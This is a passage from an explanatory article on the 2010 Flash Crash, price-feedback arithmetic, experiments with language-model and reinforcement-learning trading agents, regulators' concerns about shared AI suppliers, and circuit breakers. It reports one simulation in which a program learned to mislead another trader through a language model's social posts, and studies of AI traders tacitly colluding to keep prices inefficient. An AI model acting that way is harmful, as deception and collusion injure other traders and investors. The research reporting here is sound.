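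High-frequency trading firms were also suspected of causing the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, used records that identify every trading account. The 16 accounts they classify as high-frequency traders responded to falling prices as they had on the previous three days, while the slower market makers changed their behaviour during the crash. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the fund's order. Each firm's limit on its holdings made sense for that firm, and testing its program on an ordinary day would have revealed no fault.

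Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never submitted orders for immediate sale, which would make it a less likely cause of the crash. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, whose study Kirilenko and colleagues quote, found that half of the program's orders were for immediate sale.

Menkveld and Yueshen emphasise a different weakness, the link between prices on different exchanges. Similar investments normally cost the same wherever they trade because traders buy where the price is low and sell where it is high. According to INSEAD Knowledge, these prices moved apart just before the crash, and the shares that lost the link first also crashed first. A seller on one exchange then had to rely on the buyers there. Their paper, *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, describes this evidence as suggestive. The evidence is compatible with the regulators'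 account, since a large sale does more damage when it can reach fewer buyers.

None of these explanations requires the programs to have understood each other. E-mini traders could see prices and quantities but not who was trading. The crash resulted from the combined actions of many participants, although the human staff who stopped buying were partly acting on mistaken ideas about what others knew.

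### How a fall can feed itself

Suppose that every 1% fall in price triggers sales that push the price down by a further *r*%. That second fall triggers sales that push it down by *r*²%, and so on. The total fall, in per cent, is

$$1+r+r^2+r^3+\cdots = \frac{1}{1-r}, \qquad 0 \le r < 1.$$

| *r* | Total fall after an initial 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 20% |
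| 1 | No limit |

A small change in *r* has a much larger effect when *r* is close to 1 than when it is low. The formula measures every fall as a percentage of the original price and assumes that *r* stays constant. In a real market, *r* drops once sellers run out of things to sell or low prices attract buyers, so even a fall that starts with *r* at 1 eventually stops.

The value of *r* depends on the buyers as well as the sellers. If a 1% fall triggers sales of $1 billion, and it takes $2 billion of sales to move the price by 1%, then *r* is 0.5. When buyers leave, it takes fewer sales to move the price, so *r* rises. E-mini buy orders had shrunk by 55% before the fund began to sell. If *r* had been 0.4 that morning, and the sales needed to move the price by 1% had also fallen by 55%, *r* would have risen to 0.4/0.45, or about 0.89. An initial 1% fall would then have grown to 9% in total,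 instead of 1.7%.

Correlated behaviour can also raise *r*. Suppose nine of ten firms sell after a fall, each adding 0.1 to *r*, while the tenth uses a different model that buys after a fall, which subtracts 0.1. Then *r* is 0.8 and the total fall is 5%. If the tenth firm switches to the others' model, *r* rises to 1. The switch may be sensible for that firm, especially if the popular model usually trades better, but it removes the only buyer limiting the fall.

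### Language models as traders

Whether language models would make such falls worse depends on how they respond to price changes. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested 14 models in an artificial market based on a well-known experiment with people. Twenty agents running the same model each start with 100 units of cash and four shares, and trade for 20 rounds. A share pays 0.4 or 1.0 per round with equal probability, so 0.7 on average, and cash earns 5% interest. A share is therefore worth 0.7/0.05 = 14, because 14 in cash would earn the same. A fixed payment for every share at the end keeps this value constant.

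The table shows the typical distance between the market price and 14, calculated as the square root of the average squared error that Ouyang and Sui report.

| Model used by all 20 agents | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |

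The share price was almost exactly right in some markets and far off in others. Averaged over all the models, it rose well above 14 and then came back down, as in a bubble. Two versions of Llama with the same number of parameters were near opposite ends of the range, so a routine update could change how a whole market behaves. These models are no longer current, and the result for any one of them is weak evidence of how its successors would behave.

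The bubbles grew through feedback like that in the formula, except that it pushed prices up. When the latest return was 10 percentage points higher, agents forecast a return about 6 points higher over the next ten rounds. They traded on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. Their extra buy orders raised the price in the next round, which seemed to confirm the forecasts.

Many agents also seem to have known that the share was overpriced. Another language model scored their notes and more often found a plan to buy anyway and resell later when the price was above 14. An agent with this plan acts on an expectation about what the others will do, unlike the fund's program in 2010. The expectation is correct as long as the others keep buying, but the agents can't all sell before the price falls.

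Ouyang and Sui also ran markets with 12 agents from each of two models. In several of these, the pricing error fell between those of the two models alone. Adding DeepSeek V3 to a market of GPT-4o mini agents, for example, greatly reduced the bubble. In other pairings, the error was about as large as with the more bubble-prone model alone. Agents in this market can't borrow or sell shares they don't own, which limits what a sceptical agent can do once it has sold its shares.

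Prompts had a large effect. Bubbles grew when Ouyang and Sui told every agent to follow trends and ride the bubble, and shrank when they told every agent to concentrate on the share's underlying value. More reasoning appears to be a weaker remedy. Ouyang and Sui cite a 2026 study by Cartea and colleagues in which more reasoning reduced speculation but did not eliminate it.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, describes similar results in other simulated markets. In TwinMarket, which had up to 1,000 agents, optimism spread until it produced bubbles. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, agents with similar prompts traded alike. The survey also describes a trading program that controlled a language model's posts on a simulated social network. The program learned to mislead another trader that followed the network's mood, and this raised the program's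 profit by about 50%.

### Copying other traders and following the price

In other experiments, language models seem steadier than people. Hansen and Lee (2025), who work in the Federal Reserve System, repeated classic studies of herding with language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. In these studies, an investor has some private information and also sees what others did. The models relied mainly on their own information and made more rational decisions than people, and Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. Ouyang and Sui report that Henning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, also found that language models trade more rationally than people.

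These findings don't necessarily conflict with the bubbles. The herding experiments measure whether an agent ignores its private information to copy others. In the bubble market, every agent knows the same facts about the share and sees the same price history. An agent that resists copying individual traders can still follow a price trend that all the agents create together.

The herding result also depends on the prompt. By explicitly guiding the models to maximise profit, Hansen and Lee could induce them to herd whenever herding was the best choice. A trading firm is likely to give its agents the same instruction. As in an information cascade, copying can be right for each trader and still keep private information out of the price.

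The type of AI also matters. In *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. An investor has more reason to withdraw if it expects others to, because early withdrawals can leave losses for those who stay. Investors that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments, generally coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Language models behaved differently, so a regulator can't use tests of one kind of trading agent to predict how another will behave in a panic.

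### Traders that learn to hold back

Trading agents can also harm a market without causing a crash. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders that have information about an asset's value and learn by reinforcement. If one trades heavily, the price moves towards the true value and the others lose their advantage, so they all earn more when they all trade cautiously and the price stays wrong for longer. The traders reached these higher profits without communicating.

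Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happens. In one, the programs respond to a price that moves too far by trading heavily, which punishes whichever of them stopped cooperating. This works only when little random trading obscures the signal and many other investors trade without regard to information. Under other conditions, the cause is what Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. A program tries heavy trading, loses money through bad luck and drops the strategy for good, even though it would have made money on average.

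Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues say there was none. Economists also use the word for tacit collusion, which needs no agreement, and the price trigger fits that use. Brown's objection is stronger for over-pruning, where the programs make the same learning error and no threat restrains their trading. As in the pricing experiments, a better learning method should correct the learning error but not the price-trigger collusion.

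### What regulators conclude about shared models

In February 2025, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could make markets more volatile by leading to herding and concentrated risk, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). That October, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that advises financial authorities, published a report on how to monitor such risks. The report covers financial firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers, including how critical each supplier is and how easily a firm could replace it. The FSB had already listed "market correlations" among AI-related vulnerabilities in 2024. The FSB also plans to watch for areas where trading may become correlated, A-Team Insight reports.

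Dependence on a supplier and correlated trading are separate risks. If one company's model goes offline, every firm that uses it loses the service at once, even if the firms had been trading in opposite directions. Firms with different suppliers can still trade alike if their models learned from similar data. Counting suppliers therefore measures dependence much better than it measures correlated trading. The FSB's announcement of chair Andrew Bailey's August 2026 letter to G20 finance ministers highlighted cyberattacks and the resilience of suppliers as the main concerns about the most advanced models.

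Researchers can measure correlated trading with a statistic named after Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny. For a given share, they take the difference between the proportion of traders who buy and the proportion normally expected, then subtract the difference that chance alone would produce. If 70 of 100 traders buy where 50 would be normal, the difference is 0.20. Chance would produce about 0.04, so the score is 0.16. Researchers can't tell from a high score whether the traders copied each other, read the same news or used the same model.

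*AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that none of the studies it reviews has applied this measure to AI agents in live trading or recorded how agents at different firms coordinate there. Regulators have good reasons to watch for correlated trading, but they do not yet have evidence of how much of it results from shared language models.

### Pausing the market

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading after a sharp price move. The one that halted E-mini trading in 2010 acts when a chain of automatic sell orders is about to push the price outside a set range, which was then six index points in either direction. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades occur. The market then reopens with an auction that matches the waiting orders at one price.

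No trader has to understand the others for this to work. The pause interrupts the loop between sales and prices, and the auction gathers buyers who might otherwise have arrived one at a time. In the example with *r* = 0.9, a halt after the first five steps would stop trading with the price down 4.1%. But the price will still fall by the full 10% once trading resumes, unless the halt brings in new buyers or leads some sellers to change their minds.

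Both seem to have happened in 2010, since selling pressure eased and buying interest rose during the five-second pause. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the pause caused the recovery. They found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund arrived later and later during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label these trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could now tell old prices from new ones. The pause may also have been necessary for prices to recover, but not enough by itself.

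The rule also acted late. Six points was only about 0.6% of the E-mini's price at the day's low of 1056, but the E-mini had already lost more than 5% in under five minutes, in steps too small to trigger the halt. The pause covered only the E-mini, and some of the worst share prices came after it had started to recover, partly because firms' own safety systems had stopped them from buying while others' sell orders kept arriving. A pause can briefly stop a fall if it applies to everyone, but it makes the fall worse if it removes only buyers. The SEC responded by introducing circuit breakers for every share in the S&P 500.

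When a circuit breaker halts trading, language-model traders could use the pause to look for news and reconsider. If they all run on the same model, however, they may all reach the same conclusion and queue to sell when the market reopens. Agents that know the price that triggers the halt may also rush to sell before the market reaches it. Circuit breakers also do nothing to stop a price from drifting upwards for weeks.

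To curb slow bubbles, Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators require trading agents' prompts to tell them to focus on underlying value. In their experiment, every agent could calculate that a share was worth 14. But nobody knows the true value of a real company, so agents with the same model and the same required instruction might all settle on the same wrong estimate, leaving few traders to bet against it.
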